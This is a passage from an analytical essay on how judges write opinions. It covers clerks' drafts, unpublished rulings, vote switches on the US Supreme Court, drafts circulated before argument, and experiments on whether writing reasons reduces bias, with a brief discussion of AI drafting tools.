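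Alex Kozinski, another federal appeals judge, thought clerks made judges more honest, since any clerk "worth his salt" will challenge unconvincing reasons. Posner replied that few clerks dare to argue with a much older judge who can fire them. Blackmun's clerk did so in Garcia, but this check depends on the clerk's courage and the judge's willingness to hear objections.

Wald saw little harm in letting clerks draft opinions. She argued that the judge's essential work is to choose the result and the grounds, and that a good clerk can turn them into a clear opinion without any loss to the law. This is hard to reconcile with her view that the true test comes when the writing judge reasons it out on paper. Most judges she knew had clerks write the first draft, so it was often a clerk who did that reasoning.

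In his best-known remark on the subject, Leflar said the poorest opinions came from judges who took no pride in them and regarded writing them as a chore. A judge may take less pride in an opinion a clerk wrote, and so be more willing to let a weak argument through.

Judges usually defend delegation by citing lack of time. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said she would have liked to write all her opinions herself but didn't have time. Posner counted 75 of her opinions over five terms, or 15 a year. He allowed four hours for each first draft, for a total of 60 hours a year, which is 3% of a 2,000-hour working year. At the same speed, Wald's yearly output would have taken 160 to 180 hours, or 8 to 9%. Most judges may need more than four hours per draft, and appeals judges also have many unpublished rulings to get through.

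### Rulings with little or no writing

In the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones. About 74% were therefore unpublished, with the share ranging from 47% in one region to 87% in another. At the time, lawyers could not cite the unpublished opinions as authority, and Wald says that clerks drafted most of them. Judges finished the great majority within hours or days of argument or conference. She thought that writing so quickly, to explain a settled result that would not bind later cases, left no room for second thoughts.

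Wald accepted that most of the unpublished decisions probably reached the right result. Courts are supposed to leave decisions unpublished only in clear cases, but they did not always follow that rule. When a bar committee applied her court's own criteria to its unpublished decisions, it questioned the choice not to publish in 40% of them. In one year, a prominent judge on the court wrote 23 published opinions and 31 unpublished ones, while an equally distinguished colleague wrote 34 published and 3 unpublished.

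She had also seen judges who would otherwise have dissented accept a result they disliked, provided that it did not become a precedent. This is the reverse of an opinion that won't write, because the judge will cast the vote only if the reasons don't bind the court later. This evidence is anecdotal too, but it suggests that the prospect of binding later cases affects votes.

Since 2007 a federal rule has let lawyers cite new unpublished opinions, though courts may still deny them the force of precedent. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* (Milner, 2025) reports that nine of the 42 states with an intermediate appeal court let that court decide appeals without writing anything. Leaving a ruling unexplained can also protect it from review. In Florida, one way to get a case heard by the state's highest court is to show that lower courts are in conflict, but a litigant cannot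 use an unexplained ruling to show this.

### Drafts written with AI tools

Milner expects AI to change how these courts write. She predicts that the quality of their decisions will fall if they adopt it by reflex under their present rules, but could rise if they first work out what a good opinion requires. She rejects the excuse that little is lost when judges write less because clerks draft most of the opinions anyway. A court that accepts this excuse has little reason to object to drafts by a machine.

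In the research she reviews, psychologists divide writing into planning, putting ideas into sentences and reviewing the result, and find that skilled writers keep moving between the three. A judge who gives an AI tool an outline and then checks its draft still plans and reviews, but the tool writes the sentences. The judge might therefore lose the chance to find that an idea cannot be put into a sensible sentence and go back to the plan.

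A clerk who gets stuck can tell the judge, while a language model may write fluently for whichever side it is given. The judge could ask for a draft for each side, as Côté recommends trying to prove the opposite of one's conclusion. But if both drafts read well, the judge has to find the flaw by reading, and Côté distrusts reading as a test. He says that judgments he suspects of being ghostwritten often look acceptable at first, and that their contradictions are noticed only when a later case depends on the same point.

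AI could also help judges do more of their own writing. Milner notes that working memory is limited, so a writer who spends less of it on spelling and transcription has more left for the argument. Côté recommends that the judge rough out the analysis of the important issues and let others add the routine passages and detailed citations. A court could give that routine work to an AI tool if someone checked the citations, but the judge would still have to find out whether the central argument can be written.

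## Votes switched between the judges' conference and the published decision

Traynor and Wald relied on memory when they wrote about judges who changed a result while drafting the opinion. Historians of the US Supreme Court can check some changes of this kind, because many justices wrote down how everyone voted at the conference after argument and later left their notes to libraries. A vote switch is a change of side between the conference vote and the published decision.

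Only the nine justices attend the conference, so their notes are nearly the only evidence of it. The justices used to keep these notes in docket books, small lockable volumes that Urofsky (2015), in *Introduction*, compares to a teenager's diary. Some entries list only the votes, while others are close to a transcript. Scholars count switched votes by comparing the votes in these notes with the published ones.

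Many of the docket books are gone. The legal historian Barry Cushman reports that Justice James McReynolds burned his at the end of every term (*The Hughes Court Docket Books*, in the journal issue that Urofsky introduces). More recent justices record votes on single-page docket sheets. Black and Johnson (2018) point out in *Behind the Velvet Curtain* that these sheets show each justice's side but not the reasons for it. To learn the reasons, scholars need a justice's notes on the discussion, which may be in private shorthand. For example, in a 1989 case on flag burning, Blackmun recorded Kennedy's view as "flag wd b unscathed despite opin".

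### How often justices switch

In 1968 the political scientist J. Woodford Howard claimed that "hardly any major decision" of the 1940s had reached the public without a significant change in votes and wording. He had looked at a small number of important cases. Saul Brenner later counted switches in many more. According to *Documenting Strategic Interaction on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein and Knight, 1995), he found at least one switch in 61% of cases under Chief Justice Fred Vinson and 55% under Earl Warren. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who think justices simply vote their political preferences, preferred Brenner's finding that 86% of individual votes under Vinson stayed the same. The two Vinson figures can both be right, because a case has up to nine votes and a single switch is enough to count it as changed.

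Epstein and Knight used Justice William Brennan's records to make their own counts for the Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger. Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996) studied the same court in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*.

| Study | Court and period | Cases with at least one switch | Votes switched | Cases in which the result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
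| Brenner (1980) | Vinson Court, 1946–53 | 61% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Brenner (1982) | Warren Court, 1956–67 | 55% | – | – |
| Maltzman and Wahlbeck | Burger Court, 1969–85 | 36.6% | 7.5% | – |
| Epstein and Knight | Burger Court, 1983 term | about 50% | – | 9.6% |
| Epstein and Knight | Burger Court, important cases, 1969–85 | nearly 70% | – | 21.4% |

Much of the gap between the two Burger Court studies probably comes from different definitions of a switch. Epstein and Knight counted a switch when a justice passed at conference and voted later, while Maltzman and Wahlbeck used a stricter definition. It is unclear whether important cases produce more switches. They did in Epstein and Knight's counts, but on the Vinson Court 91% of votes in major cases stayed the same, slightly more than in cases generally.

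Maltzman and Wahlbeck's two figures together suggest that justices tend to switch in the same cases. If each of nine justices had switched independently 7.5% of the time, at least one would have done so in half of all cases:

1 − 0.925⁹ ≈ 0.50

The actual share was 36.6%, so the switches were concentrated in fewer cases, with an average of about 1.8 in each. Some clustering would happen anyway because some cases are harder than others. But we would also expect it if several justices were reacting to the same circulated opinion, whereas a justice who got stuck on a private draft would at first switch alone.

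The last column of the table gives a rough upper limit on how often drafting changes the winner. In the 1983 term the result changed in 15 of 157 cases. Even if failed drafts caused all of those changes, that is fewer than one case in ten, and the true share must be lower because some of the changes had other causes. The limit doesn't cover the period before the first vote, when a justice may already have rejected a result she expected to have trouble defending.

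Changes of rationale are far more common than changes of winner. Epstein and Knight found an important change in the policy or rationale between the first circulated draft and the published opinion in 53% of their cases. About a third of those cases had no vote switch. The comparison starts with the first draft that colleagues saw, so it misses anything the author had already abandoned in private.

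### Kennedy's draft and Roberts's reported switch

Kennedy's memo in Lee v. Weisman, the 1992 school-prayer case, is unusually direct evidence that a justice changed sides while drafting. A student in Providence, Rhode Island, had objected to prayers at public school graduations, and two lower federal courts had ruled the prayers unconstitutional. Kennedy first drafted an opinion overturning those rulings, but by the time he wrote to Blackmun on 30 March, he had redrafted it "to rule in favor of the objecting student" (Education Week, 2004). The new version covered both middle school and high school ceremonies. The justices exchanged further ideas before the Court issued the opinion on 24 June (Education Week, 2004).

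The timing makes it unlikely that Kennedy switched after reading a dissent. By custom, the other justices hold back their opinions until the justice writing for the majority has circulated a first draft. If Kennedy had not yet circulated his, he probably had no dissent to read. He also explained the switch at the time, in a private memo, where he had less reason to polish the story than in a memoir.

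Still, the memo is better evidence of when he changed his mind than of why. Almost five months had passed since the argument, and in that time he could have talked to his clerks or kept thinking about the case. He might also have had doubts from the start, since he was casting a deciding vote on school prayer.

Four justices found acceptable reasons for the result that Kennedy had abandoned. Justice Antonin Scalia published a dissent defending the prayers, and three other justices joined it. He dismissed the majority's argument that the ceremony coerced students as "psychology practiced by amateurs", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lee v. Weisman* recounts. Kennedy seems to have stopped believing in the original result, rather than still wanting it and finding no way to justify it. When one justice's switch decides a five-to-four case, the dissenters usually publish an opinion for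 the result that the switcher gave up, so the switch alone doesn't establish that the result couldn't be justified in writing. One judge may be unable to write an opinion that another writes easily.

The evidence that Chief Justice John Roberts switched his vote in NFIB v. Sebelius is weaker. In June 2012 the Court upheld, by five votes to four, the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans have health insurance or pay a penalty. Days later the reporter Jan Crawford, citing "two knowledgeable sources", wrote that Roberts had changed sides. According to Black and Johnson's account of her report, he and the other conservatives had been ready at the conference to strike down the requirement.

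In his published opinion, Roberts agreed with the four dissenters that Congress could not impose the requirement under its power over commerce, but he upheld the penalty as a tax. The opinion therefore contains much of the argument for striking the law down, the result he had reportedly abandoned, along with a narrow ground for upholding it. He may have written it that way because he had begun an opinion against the law and could not answer the tax argument. He may equally have done so because he wanted to keep the Court out of a fight with the elected branches, or because he was seeking a compromise with the liberal justices.

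There is no public memo from Roberts to help choose between these explanations. Crawford's readers also can't judge what her sources knew or why they talked. In 2018 Black and Johnson expected the records of the case to stay private for some time.

### Who switches, and when

The competing explanations for vote switches make different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should switch | When |
|---|---|---|
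| The author's own draft fails | The justice writing the opinion | Before colleagues see a draft |
| Someone else's opinion persuades | Any reader, sometimes several at once | After a draft or dissent circulates |
| Bargaining | Justices who could accept the result on different terms | When the author changes the wording |
| Going along with the majority | Dissenters | Late, once the result is safe |
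| Outside pressure | Anyone, mainly in prominent cases | After press coverage or political threats |
| A tentative first vote | Justices who passed or hesitated | At any time, even without a draft |

Most known switches are toward the majority, which the failed-draft explanation doesn't account for. The justice who writes the Court's opinion starts in the majority, so a justice whose draft fails should leave it. Cushman studied 59 major cases from 1929 to 1933 and found that by far the most common change was for justices who had dissented or passed at conference to join the majority. *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (Cushman, 2016) extended the work to 62 major decisions from the next three terms. McReynolds and Pierce Butler, two of the Court's most stubborn conservatives, switched to the majority most often. Cushman attributes the Court's high rate of unanimity to a custom among the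 older justices of accepting the majority's judgment after losing at conference.

Failed drafts could also explain some of these cases, since a justice who starts writing a dissent may find that it doesn't hold up. Cushman warns that docket books cannot show whether a justice was persuaded or merely went along.

Justices' letters occasionally show why they switched their votes. In a 1984 case, Justices Brennan and Blackmun voted at conference to affirm the lower court. Brennan then joined Justice William Rehnquist's opinion reversing it. Blackmun wrote to Rehnquist that he would offer a "graveyard dissent", meaning one that a justice doesn't publish, and "go along in this case". Both justices switched sides, but Blackmun's letter gives no sign that he had changed his mind.

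Bargaining between judges is well documented. Epstein and Knight found that in more than half of the cases they studied, at least one justice asked the opinion's author for changes or offered to join in return for them. The share was 65% in important cases and 43% in the 1983 term. These figures are probably too low, because they worked from the papers of Brennan and Justice Thurgood Marshall, who did not receive every private memo. Wald describes similar deals on her own court, where a judge who would otherwise dissent may accept an unwelcome result if the author avoids an unwelcome rationale.

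Some bargaining between judges changes no votes, so it does not appear in counts of switched votes. In Craig v. Boren (1976), which concerned a state law setting different drinking ages for men and women, Burger told Brennan that he was "available" to join the majority if the opinion did not make sex discrimination too hard for states to defend. When Brennan circulated his draft, Burger replied that its test went further than he could accept, and he did not change his vote. If Brennan had given way on the test, Burger's vote would have counted as a switch.

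Vote switches caused by outside pressure are harder to trace. Historians have often claimed that Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes changed his vote to turn five-to-four decisions into six-to-three ones and so increase public confidence in them. Cushman found little support for this in the sources that could best confirm it.

Justices did not always cast a firm or sincere vote at conference. In Youngberg v. Romeo (1982), four justices voted to vacate the lower court's judgment, two voted to affirm and three did not vote. In Garcia, according to Epstein and Knight, the conference split four to four before Burger eventually supplied the fifth vote. Burger also sometimes voted against his real preference so he could be in the majority and choose who wrote the opinion. A justice who later drops an insincere vote may not have changed his mind.

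Cushman found no sign that new justices switched votes more often than their colleagues, even though they should be the most likely to doubt the right answer. Owen Roberts and Benjamin Cardozo, the two newcomers in his earlier study, were among the least likely to change position.

Maltzman and Wahlbeck compared several explanations using a statistical model of how each factor affects the chance of a switch. They concluded that Burger Court justices switched mainly for strategic reasons, to move the law closer to the policy they wanted given what their colleagues were likely to do. Uncertainty and institutional pressures mattered only in limited instances. This is good evidence that failed drafts are not the usual cause of switches. But at most one justice in nine is writing the opinion of the Court, so a cause that affects only authors, as failed drafts do, could change some results and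 still account for very few switches.

A better test would compare the opinion's author with the other members of the same conference majority. If drafting changes minds, authors should leave the majority more often than colleagues who are waiting to read the draft. But chief justices don't choose authors at random, and if Blackmun was right about how Burger chose them, the comparison would be misleading. Reassigned cases are no better as evidence, because an author can lose an opinion without having changed his mind. Hughes often took opinions away from Justice Willis Van Devanter, a notoriously slow writer.

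### Drafts written before the argument

Some courts write a draft decision before oral argument. *Distributing Draft Decisions Before Oral Argument on Appeal* (Hummels, 2004) examines two that also send the draft to both sides. At an Arizona appeal court in Tucson, one judge prepares the draft, usually before the panel has discussed the case, and the court warns on the cover sheet that the draft may change entirely. At a California appeal court in Riverside, the judges take a preliminary vote on the draft before sending it out.

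Critics fear that an early draft locks in the result. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, thought that people become more committed to a view once they have written it down. Justice Thomas Hollenhorst of the Riverside court thought that showing the draft to the lawyers had the opposite effect, because judges cannot listen to someone show that an opinion is wrong and then issue it unchanged. One Tucson lawyer brought posters to court that compared the draft's wording with the insurance contract to show that the contract had been misread. He won the case, which his client would have lost under the draft.

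Such reversals are uncommon:

| Court and period | Cases | Result changed after the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson, 1986 (civil cases) | 148 | 8 (5%) |
| Tucson, 2002 | 34 | 4 (12%) |
| Riverside, 1993–94 (argued cases) | 114 | 4 (3.5%) |
| Another California court, 1993–94 (drafts kept private) | 122 | 1 (0.8%) |

The reasoning and wording changed more often than the result. In the 1986 sample, the Tucson judges revised 46 drafts without changing who won and left 87 unchanged.

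Hollenhorst took the California comparison as evidence that showing drafts to the lawyers makes judges more willing to change them. The numbers are too small to establish that. If showing drafts made no difference, chance would put at least four of the five reversals in Riverside about one time in six. The lawyers also affected which cases reached argument. In another 78 cases at Riverside, they gave up their right to argue after seeing the draft, and many of them presumably had little hope of changing it. Including those cases lowers Riverside's reversal rate from 3.5% to 2.1%.

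Most of the drafts may have been kept because they were right. Only a comparison with similar cases decided without an early draft could show whether an early draft makes judges reluctant to change their minds. In Tucson, a reversal doesn't even show that the judge who wrote the draft reconsidered, because only one judge had endorsed it and the other two may have disagreed.

The counts start too late to measure the effect of writing itself. A judge who finds that a result can't be justified in writing will usually do so before finishing the draft, and will then send out a draft for the other side. If the result in that draft stands after argument, the case is counted as unchanged. Hummels learned that when a Tucson judge gets stuck, the panel sometimes meets to discuss the case before anyone drafts an opinion. More rarely, the judge writes two drafts with opposite results, and the court may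 give both to the lawyers.

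## Experiments in which judges wrote reasons before, after or not at all

The justices' papers can't show how a justice would have voted with no opinion to write. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving many judges the same invented case and randomly choosing which of them write reasons, and when. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, ran several experiments of this kind on Chinese judges taking courses at a judicial college in Hangzhou.

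### A crash on the way to the hospital

In the case used for the experiment on order, an office worker named Wang hit Yue, a senior associate at an international law firm, with his motorcycle. Wang was rushing his pregnant wife to hospital after her waters broke. Yue spent 56 days in hospital and claimed 229,369 yuan in lost income, about three years of Wang's pay. Wang admitted fault but asked the court to reduce the sum because his family could not afford it. According to Liu, the law required full payment, while sympathy favoured a reduction.

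Reason-first judges typed their reasons on one page and gave the verdict on the next, while verdict-first judges did the reverse. Of the 37 reason-first judges, 24 (65%) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 verdict-first judges (32%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand. The average award was 183,490 yuan (80% of the claim) among reason-first judges and 138,402 yuan (60%) among verdict-first judges.

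With so few judges, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percentage points. Even 12 points would be a large effect from swapping two pages of a web form. Each judge decided the case only once, so nobody could observe a judge changing sides. The 33-point gap is a net figure, so if writing first also turned some judges in Wang's favour, the order mattered to more than a third of them.

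On the last page, Liu asked the judges how confident they were in their decisions. Average confidence was 69% among verdict-first judges and 56% among reason-first judges. Liu attributes the difference to the verdict-first judges having convinced themselves of a decision they had already made.

However, the two groups had different writing tasks. Reason-first judges answered two questions, one on the legal basis of Yue's claim and one on the legal basis of Wang's, while verdict-first judges had a box for their reasoning. So the reason-first judges wrote earlier, but they also had instructions to think about the law and to consider both sides. Either instruction might have raised the awards without any change of order.

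Some evidence suggests that attention to legal text is enough to reduce the influence of sympathy. Katz (2025) tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy swayed them less when they were told to follow a law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider policy or the legislature's intent.

Another of Liu's experiments supports the same conclusion. A dying man had left 40,000 yuan to his mistress instead of the wife who nursed him, and the judges had to decide whether to enforce the will. Some first had to write an explanation of a difficult, unrelated doctrine of property law. Of these judges, 27 of 40 enforced the will in full, compared with 17 of the 37 who went straight to the decision. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.056). If it is real, writing about law can make judges follow legal rules more closely even when the writing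 doesn't justify a decision.

Liu also tried to test whether expecting readers makes a difference, in a separate experiment with 57 judges. Some were told that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions without knowing their names. The case was an insurance claim for a man who had drowned while rescuing a child. Almost the same share of judges in each group awarded the family full payment, 16 of the 25 who expected readers and 18 of the 29 who did not. Discussion by students is a poor substitute for scrutiny by an appeal court or a newspaper, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory that critical readers keep judges careful.

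### A bribe in the stolen handbag

Liu's other main experiment, with 145 judges, compared decisions made after writing reasons with decisions made without writing any. In the case the judges were given, three men robbed a Ms Long as she drove out of her garage, taking a handbag containing 80,360 yuan. She chased their motorcycle in her car and knocked it over, and one of the robbers died. The judges had to choose between legitimate self-defence, which meant acquittal, and excessive self-defence, which meant a conviction for manslaughter. They then set a sentence.

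Half the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official, that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that another court would deal with the bribery. Liu treats these details as legally irrelevant. That is probably right, although a judge might think someone chasing a bribe has less right to use force than someone chasing her own savings.

Some judges decided without writing anything. Others first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that could support each of the two verdicts. A third group had to spend at least a minute on a page with an invitation to reread the case and think.

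| | Verdict-only | Reason-first | One-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence, no bribe (years) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mean sentence, bribe (years) | 2.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Difference (years) | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Convicted, no bribe | 55.6% | 60.0% | 47.6% |
| Convicted, bribe | 70.8% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Time before deciding (seconds) | 206 | 322 | 284 |
| Confidence | 71.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% |

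The bribe nearly tripled the average sentence when judges wrote no reasons. When they wrote reasons first, it added about four months, which could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, only one judge said that feelings about litigants often influenced their decisions. Most said such feelings influenced them only in extreme circumstances.

It is tempting to conclude that writing removed the bias, because the bribe had a statistically significant effect in one group and not in the other. But a small group can miss a real effect, so we have to test whether the two effects differ from each other. Statisticians call this an interaction test:

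Reduction in the effect of the bribe = 1.30 − 0.34 = 0.96 years

The standard error is 0.53 years, so the plausible range runs from about −0.1 to 2.0 years. Writing may have removed the whole bias or had no effect. The p-value is about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The later journal article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), describes judges who wrote first as "significantly less affected" by the bribe, a firmer claim than this test in the dissertation supports.

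The effect on conviction rates is no clearer. The bribe raised the rate by 15 points in the verdict-only group and by 14 points after a pause, and lowered it by 3 points when judges wrote first, but none of these differences is statistically significant. In the verdict-only group, the bribe seems to have acted mostly by lengthening sentences. If the averages count an acquittal as zero, judges who convicted gave about 2.9 years with the bribe and 1.3 without it.

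The experiment is a poor example of "it won't write", where a judge abandons a decision because she can't justify it on paper. The judges who wrote reasons first wrote about guilt and were never asked to justify a sentence, yet the effect appeared in the sentences. A judge who dropped a four-year sentence therefore can't have done so because she failed to defend it in writing. She may have calmed down, or thought harder about the whole case.

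The results from the pause group support that reading. Pausing narrowed the gap between the sentences about as much as writing did, although the interaction test is slightly weaker (0.97 years, with a standard error of 0.59). Judges who wrote spent nearly two minutes longer on the case, and those who paused spent a little over one minute longer. With about 20 judges in each half of the pause group, we can't say that waiting works as well as writing, but these figures don't suggest that writing did anything more. If time is what matters, a judge who sleeps on a decision could gain the same benefit without writing an opinion.

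### The waiter with a previous conviction

Writing reasons might also have made sentences more alike by making judges ignore everything unusual about a defendant, including facts that should count. Liu checked this with what the dissertation calls a placebo test. The same judges sentenced a restaurant worker who had gone unpaid for three months and stole 23,172 yuan from other people's drawers. Half the judges were told that he had recently left prison after a previous theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence.

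The previous conviction added 1.05 years in the verdict-only group, about 1.0 years in the reason-first group and 0.85 years after a pause. Judges who wrote reasons first apparently still took account of a fact that the law required them to consider. But this comparison is no more precise than the one for the bribe. The standard error for the effect of writing was half a year, so writing could have reduced the influence of the previous conviction by most of a year without the test detecting it.

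The writing task had also changed. In the bribery case, judges wrote reasons for each possible verdict, but in the theft case they wrote why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. The placebo test therefore tested the effect of asking judges to defend one answer, which is closer to what they do in an ordinary opinion.

That difference may explain why writing first lowered confidence by 7 points in the bribery case but raised it by 6 in the theft case, though the rise was only marginally significant. Liu thinks judges' feelings conflicted with the law in the bribery case but not in the theft case. But people may also become less sure after listing arguments for both sides, and more sure after defending their own answer. The crash case fits this second explanation, since the less confident judges had written out the legal basis of both claims, while the more confident ones had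 explained a verdict they had already given.

If that is right, what a judge has to write matters as well as when. A judge who drafts an opinion for the side that won the conference vote defends one answer, even though the vote can still change. Côté's advice to try proving the opposite of one's conclusion is closer to what Liu asked of judges in the bribery case.

The 2018 article also reports a study in which Liu had judges leave the writing of reasons to someone else, as American judges leave drafts to law clerks, and found that this reinforced their biases. Posner feared that a clerk would write for the side the judge had chosen and not mention any problems. Liu's finding suggests a further risk, that a judge who knows someone else will write the reasons may feel freer to follow a first reaction.

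### Arguments for and against a witness

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2017) also had Swedish judges write arguments for both sides, in an experiment reported in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*. They sent a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and received 239 usable replies. Another 372 replies came from lay judges, ordinary citizens who sit alongside the professionals.

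The questionnaire described an assault trial in which one witness had served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges rated how much this damaged his credibility, on a four-step scale from "not at all" to "strongly". Before answering, some had to give reasons why the conviction would matter and why it would not.

Among professional judges, 76% of those who wrote nothing and 79% of those who wrote reasons said the conviction was irrelevant. The difference was more noticeable at the other end of the scale, where seven of the 143 who wrote nothing thought the conviction clearly or strongly damaging, but none of the 96 who wrote reasons did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reduced the weight these judges gave the conviction, which they call "at best weak evidence". For lay judges the probability was only 38%, so if anything they gave the conviction slightly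 more weight when they wrote reasons.

There was little bias for writing to remove, since three-quarters of the professionals had already dismissed the conviction. A bigger problem is that fewer professional judges returned the version that asked for reasons, and Zenker and colleagues left out anyone who received that version and wrote none. The judges who remained may have been more patient or careful, which could account for the seven missing answers at the top of the scale. Judges who disliked writing could also drop out of Liu's experiments. In the theft case, the reason-first group produced 36 usable sentencing decisions, compared with 49 and 46 in the other two groups.

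### When the rule and fairness conflict

Katz and Zamir tested the effect of giving reasons in the same kind of conflict as the crash case. They argue that earlier researchers had studied whether giving reasons reduces judges' biases, but not whether it makes people less willing to depart from a rule. They preregistered all four experiments, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try many comparisons and report only the one that worked.

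They mention that the work of writing reasons and the accountability to readers should encourage careful thinking and closer adherence to the law. Katz and Zamir (2026) later compared people with language models in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, and write that requiring reasons had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans".

That remark implies that requiring reasons affected people's decisions. It doesn't specify the direction or size of the effect, so on its own it can't confirm the crash result or show whether a 33-point gap is typical.

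### Reasons for a verdict already given

Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had sent weapons, fuel and other support to an allied force in Bosnia, knowing the force was attacking civilians. The legal question was whether a person who aids a crime is guilty only if they directed the help specifically at that crime. If so, the general would go free.

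About half the case files concerned Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the court that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The others concerned Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Neither man's attitude was relevant to the legal question, but the judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's.

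Almost none of this appeared in the judges' written reasons, which the *Online Appendix* to the 2016 article reprints. They wrote about the statute, the earlier decisions and the danger of making every arms supplier a criminal. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to say that it came too late, and voted to uphold his conviction.

Liu points out that the judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, when they could no longer revise it. Trouble writing the reasons therefore could not have changed the verdict. Having to give reasons could have constrained a judge only if the judge thought ahead to them while deciding. The judges had the opportunity to do this, because both the invitation and the instructions told them that they would have to summarise their reasoning. They knew this for the whole 50 minutes, and the defendant's character still seems to have influenced them.

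That doesn't prove the requirement was useless. Every judge had to give reasons, so there was no comparison group to show how large the gap would have been without them. The judges also had little to fear from giving a bad explanation, because Spamann had promised not to record names and to destroy any handwritten answers after copying them.

The case was also a poor test of the justification constraint, because a competent lawyer could defend either result. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used weak precedents. Some judges received an earlier decision that seemed to require specific direction, and several of those who upheld the conviction dismissed the relevant passage as dicta or said the defence had taken it out of context. Others received a decision that rejected the requirement. One judge in that group freed Horvat, reasoning that the question was still open, and another accepted the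 decision but found that general military support did not contribute enough to the crimes.

In the crash case, verdict-first judges had even less opportunity to think ahead, because the form asked for their reasons only on the page after the verdict. Each judge decided two cases, and one of the other cases in the series also ended with a request for reasons, so a judge who decided that case first could have expected another request. Only about 11 of the 44 probably had the cases in that order, too few for a useful comparison with the others.

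### What the reasons revealed to other people

Reasons that come too late to change the writer's mind can still help someone else spot a mistake that the verdict alone would not reveal. In the American experiment, three judges entered a verdict for the defendant and then explained why his conviction should stand. One began, "I would affirm". The *Online Appendix* marks these verdicts as apparent errors, and the judges probably pressed the wrong button. A court clerk would presumably have noticed the contradiction and gone back to the judge. Mahmud found the same mismatch in language models that called a faulty circuit correct and then described the fault.

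These errors also show how much a few answers can change the result of a small study. According to the appendix, 7 of the 17 judges who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction, so a gap of 45 points means that 13 of the other 15 upheld Vuković's. If we count the three mistaken entries as votes to uphold, the gap falls to 40 points. Two more of the judges who had Horvat's case gave no reasons for freeing him, and one of them wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. Leaving out those two as well reduces the gap to 33 points.

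A much larger study found a much smaller effect. In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) gave essentially the same case to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American sample. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 9 points more often (p = 0.06). Since that figure includes the Americans, the gap among judges elsewhere must have been smaller. American judges may be more susceptible, but small studies often exaggerate an effect, especially when it is striking enough to attract attention. Liu's 33 points in the crash case came from 81 judges, and I expect a larger study would find a smaller effect there too.

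Judges also leave legitimate influences out of their written reasons. Chinese courts are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019), Chinese judges decided the war crimes case, and the precedent affected their decisions even though they did not cite it. So a gap between a judge's real and stated reasons need not be a sign of bias, because the limits their profession sets on what judges write can exclude sound legal reasons as well as bad motives.

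*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) examines how Chinese judges defend a result after an improper influence. Some interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the result, or argued about whether a law applied at all. Others found or denied that one event had caused another, or that anyone could have foreseen it, and others drew different conclusions from the same facts. In Ms Long's case, a word like "excessive" makes this easy to do.

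Liu and Li conclude that careful written reasons do not guarantee that a judge has been open about the decision. Their evidence supports this, and it also shows that the justification constraint is likely to be weak wherever the law relies on elastic terms such as foreseeability. But because they list only techniques that worked, we can't tell how often a judge looked for one, found nothing suitable and gave up the preferred result.

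### Whether the stricter verdict is the better one

Liu describes the reason-first judges in the crash case as more "law-abiding" and treats this as an improvement, but also calls every case in that series close. The two-thirds of verdict-first judges who reduced the sum were wrong only if the law plainly required full payment. If it left room for a reduction, writing reasons first merely made judges stricter.

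Another experiment in the series used a murder case in which kidnappers had forced a businessman to help strangle a fellow captive. Of the 39 judges who read the arguments in plain language, 12 acquitted him, compared with 24 of the 43 whose version also gave the technical name of the possible defence. Liu counts leniency as the more deliberate choice here, because the killing saved the businessman and his nephew, but counts refusing leniency as the more deliberate choice in the crash case. Liu has a reason for each classification, but if careful thought can lead to either severity or mercy, we can't infer from a change in verdicts whether the judges thought more carefully.

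A less flattering explanation for the crash result is that reason-first judges ordered full payment because it was easier to explain. Oldfather worried that writing gives too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. A judge can state Yue's claim in one sentence with a figure, but Wang's side depends on a mortgage, elderly parents, a new baby and the panic of that evening, which are harder to turn into a legal reason.

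The bribery experiment avoids part of this problem. An irrelevant fact should not change the sentence, and we can check whether it does without knowing what the right sentence is. But judges who all gave Ms Long the same unjust sentence would also pass this test.

None of these tasks closely resembles drafting an opinion. In the bribery case, judges who wrote took about five and a half minutes, including reading, while Kennedy had months to discover that his school-prayer draft looked wrong. A longer task might produce more second thoughts because it requires a complete argument. But it might produce fewer if judges who have studied a real case for a week have, as is probable, already corrected the first impressions that judges in an experiment can correct by pausing for a minute.

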